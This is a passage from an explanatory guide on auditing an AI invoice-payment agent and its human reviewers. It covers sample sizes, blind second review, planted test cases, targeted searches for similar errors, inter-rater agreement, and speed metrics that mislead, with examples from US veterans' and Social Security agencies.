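The correction rate is 360 out of 640, or 56%. If the company audited only reviewed cases, it would get 75%. Cases that expired before anyone opened them belong in the second row, even though the software escalated them.

Suppose the reviewers recognised 384 of the 480 errors, but 24 of their instructions to stop a payment reached the bank too late or never arrived. To find those 24, the company has to compare the review software's records with the bank's. The software should record when the agent made the proposal, when someone recognised the error and when the correction took effect. An average delay can hide a few very late corrections, so the company should also report the share of corrections that took effect before the money left.

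The auditor should judge each case from the original documents, without seeing the agent's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. Otherwise, automation bias affects the audit as well as the review. A *blind second review* of this kind also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both people missed, using a method that ecologists developed for counting animals:

> estimated errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

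Suppose reviewer A finds 40 errors in a batch, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. B found 24 of A's 40 errors, which suggests that B catches 60% of all errors. B's 30 errors would then be 60% of the total, so the estimated total is 50. By the same reasoning, A catches 80%. Together they found 46 errors, so about four remain. The method assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If a clever forgery fools both of them, the true total is higher than 50.

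### How many decisions to audit

The size of a random sample depends mainly on the precision the company wants:

> sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. To estimate an error rate of about 2% to within one percentage point, the company needs 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.0001, or about 753 audits. The number is almost the same whether the sample comes from 25,600 decisions or a million. But the company needs 753 audits for each group it wants to measure separately, so auditing both rows of the table takes about 1,500, or roughly 375 hours at 15 minutes each.

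A range of 1% to 3% is also fairly wide, since the top is three times the bottom. Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point takes four times as many audits, about 3,000. The Board checks about 300 decisions a month from its two appeals systems, which gives each monthly accuracy rate a margin of about five points. Its target is 92%, so it can't tell from one month's figures whether accuracy has slipped to 88%. Combining a year's checks reduces the margin to about 1.5 points.

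More precision isn't always worth the effort. GAO found that the veterans' benefits office was checking about 39% more claims than its own precision target required. The extra checks took staff away from targeted reviews of the kinds of cases where errors were common.

A sample big enough to estimate the error rate may still be too small to estimate the correction rate. If 5% of reviewed proposals are wrong, 753 audits contain about 38 wrong ones. If reviewers corrected three-quarters of those in time, the margin of error would be about 14 points, so the company would know only that the true correction rate is probably between 61% and 89%.

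### Rare, severe errors

Suppose ten of the month's 25,600 decisions are severe errors, such as large payments to forgers. A random sample of 753 has about a one-in-four chance of including any of them, so finding none would be weak evidence that none exist. If a severe error occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the company would need to audit about 30,000 decisions for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

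Targeted sampling finds more severe errors than random sampling. The company could check every large payment to a new bank account, along with large payments approved in the last minute before the time limit. If these rules select 500 decisions that include seven of the ten severe errors, auditing those decisions would find seven, while 500 random audits would find an average of 0.2.

The targeted sample overstates the overall error rate, because seven errors in 500 is 1.4%, while the rate across all decisions is 0.04%. To estimate the overall rate, the company multiplies the error rate in each group by the group's size, adds the results and divides by the total number of decisions. It still needs random audits of the other 25,100 decisions, which contain the three severe errors that the rules missed. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022), an essay by three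 researchers who advised the US government on quality checks, describes random, stratified and targeted sampling as options for agencies. Combining them is better for a company whose errors differ widely in severity.

### Planted test cases

Because real errors are scarce, the company can also add proposals that it knows to be wrong, such as an old forged invoice with a new name and date, and make sure that no money moves whatever the reviewer decides. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

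If reviewers catch about 80% of planted errors, 246 planted cases are enough to measure the catch rate to within five points. Planting one an hour would take about six weeks of eight-hour days. The planted cases also take up reviewers' time. With seven reviewers, adding one planted case to 60 arrivals an hour increases the share of reviews that start late from 5% to nearly 7%. The company could plant fewer, but it shouldn't plant them only in quiet hours, because reviewers may miss more errors when they are busy.

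Planted cases can make reviewers look better than they are. If 1% of real proposals are wrong, adding one bad proposal an hour raises the share of wrong proposals that reviewers see to about 2.6%, which weakens the low-prevalence effect described earlier. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because they include only errors that somebody thought of. Copying errors that reviewers missed reduces this problem. The company should also plant unusual but valid invoices, since a reviewer who stops everything would otherwise get a perfect score. All test cases should be kept out of the agent's training data.

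Test cases quickly reveal a reviewer who approves without reading, because someone who catches 80% of errors has only about a one-in-3,000 chance of missing five in a row. Such testing matters most at the final check, since nobody reviews the decision afterwards. VA OIG's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) describes an employee who gave final approval to veterans' benefit decisions and inaccurately authorised thousands of them. The department considers people in that job its last line of defence against errors.

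### Searching for similar errors

An audit is much more useful when each error it finds prompts a search for others like it. Suppose an auditor finds that the company paid an invoice twice because the supplier resent it with a letter added to the invoice number. An employee searches three months of payments for pairs with the same supplier, the same amount and nearly identical invoice numbers, then checks the matches and finds 45 double payments. A random audit of 753 of the 76,800 decisions would find fewer than one of them on average. The company can ask for its money back and add the same check to the queue, so that the software escalates the next double invoice.

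This kind of search should suit AI especially well, since AI errors tend to cluster. But it finds only errors that fit the description. The company should also leave these errors out of its random sample, because adding 45 errors it had searched for would make the agent seem much worse than it is.

The Social Security Administration has built this kind of check into its work on disability claims. As Glaze and colleagues describe it, a tool called Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from a written decision and compares them with the agency's records on the claimant. It then alerts staff to about 30 kinds of possible error. For example, if a decision relies on a rule for people of a certain age, Insight can check the claimant's date of birth. Hearing staff can run it before a decision goes out, and appeals staff use it on decisions that claimants have appealed. Insight doesn't decide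 anything or recommend a particular fix, so a person still has to judge whether each alert is right.

The agency knew what to look for because it had already been recording why decisions came back. It used colour-coded "heat maps" to show how often each type of error occurred in each place. An error that was common everywhere suggested an unclear rule or a widespread misunderstanding, while one concentrated in a single place suggested a local problem. Staff then examined how particular judges handled evidence and used the results in training. They found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that usually gave an acceptable answer.

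Internal studies associated Insight with better work and faster processing, but Glaze and colleagues note that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. The tool also depends on disability decisions presenting their findings in a fixed order. An AI agent whose actions vary more would be harder to check this way, although the company can make checking easier by requiring the agent to record its reasons in a standard form.

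### When expert reviewers disagree

The sample-size formula works only if an auditor can tell whether a decision was right. If two careful auditors disagree on 4% of decisions, a measured error rate of 2% can depend more on who does the audit than on the sample size, and 753 audits no longer estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

Simple agreement rates hide this problem when errors are rare. Suppose two auditors each call 20 of the same 1,000 decisions wrong, but they agree on only ten of those. They agree about 98% of the decisions overall, although each confirms only half of the errors the other found. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

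> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked a random 2% of decisions as wrong would agree 96.1% of the time. The observed agreement is 98.0%, so kappa is (0.980 − 0.961) ÷ 0.039, or about 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The Board counts only undebatable errors. This avoids blaming judges for reasonable differences of opinion, but it treats every disputed decision as correct. If auditors agree that four decisions in 100 are wrong and disagree about another 16, the Board's method gives an error rate of 4%. Counting every decision that any auditor faults gives 20%. Reporting both figures is more informative, and the gap between them shows how much of the work depends on judgement.

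GAO recommended that the Board study how consistent its judges are. The Board refused, arguing that judges must be independent and that decisions will and should vary with the facts of each case. Curda agreed that variation doesn't necessarily mean poor decisions, but argued that large differences could show that some judges had misunderstood the law. The benefits office has run a similar study. According to GAO's *Veterans' Benefits*, ten experts reviewed 1,750 decisions about hearing loss, knee conditions and post-traumatic stress disorder. Having several experts judge the same cases separates differences between people from differences between cases, which an ordinary audit can't do.

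When the invoice company's auditors disagree, a third person could first check whether one of them overlooked a fact. If both knew the facts, the company's rule may be unclear, and rewriting it will prevent more disputes than voting on each case. Social Security's appeals staff proposed changes to policies that people kept misreading, and judges from two levels of the system meet to settle differences of interpretation. Some cases will still have more than one reasonable answer. The company should label those as disputed and leave them out of the agent's training data, or the agent will learn whichever opinion the last auditor held. If a disputed payment hasn't been made yet and would be hard to recover, the company can hold it until the dispute is settled.

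### Measures that reward speed or agreement

Suppose two employees each review 500 proposals, of which 25 are wrong. One approves everything after a glance. The other spends six minutes on each and stops 20 wrong proposals and 10 sound ones.

| | Approves everything | Reads each case |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per hour | 20 | 10 |
| Agreement with the AI | 100% | 94% |
| Final decisions that are right | 95% | 97% |
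| Wrong proposals stopped | 0% | 80% |

The first employee scores higher on speed and agreement and only slightly lower on accuracy, yet contributes nothing. The last row shows the difference between the two employees, but the company can get those figures only from planted cases or audits. It also has to report them alongside the number of sound proposals stopped.

The Board's output rose by 62%, from 52,661 decisions in 2017 to 85,288 in 2018, while its reported accuracy stayed high at 94%. Two researchers who wrote about these figures believe the accuracy score didn't reflect the effect of haste, though the judges could also have become far more efficient. One judge, describing the pressure to sign hurried decisions, told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." AFGE Local 17, a union for Board staff, commissioned an analysis of comments in a 2024 survey,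 in which employees reported sacrificing quality to meet their quotas. The union has an interest in lower quotas, and the comments come from people who chose to write them, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Feedback that explains reviewers' errors can be more useful than a score. Social Security gave its judges a tool called "How MI Doing?", which compares their output and timeliness with those of their office, their region and the country. Those comparisons alone could push judges to hurry, but the tool also shows them why their past decisions were sent back and offers training on each reason.

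People shouldn't calculate the correction rate for their own work. At the time of GAO's review, one official calculated the Board's accuracy rate, and nobody checked the calculation. The Board had also lost the original error records for two of the four years GAO examined, so GAO couldn't verify the published figures for those years. The invoice company should have someone outside the review team choose the audit sample and calculate the rate, and should keep the underlying cases so that another person can repeat the calculation.
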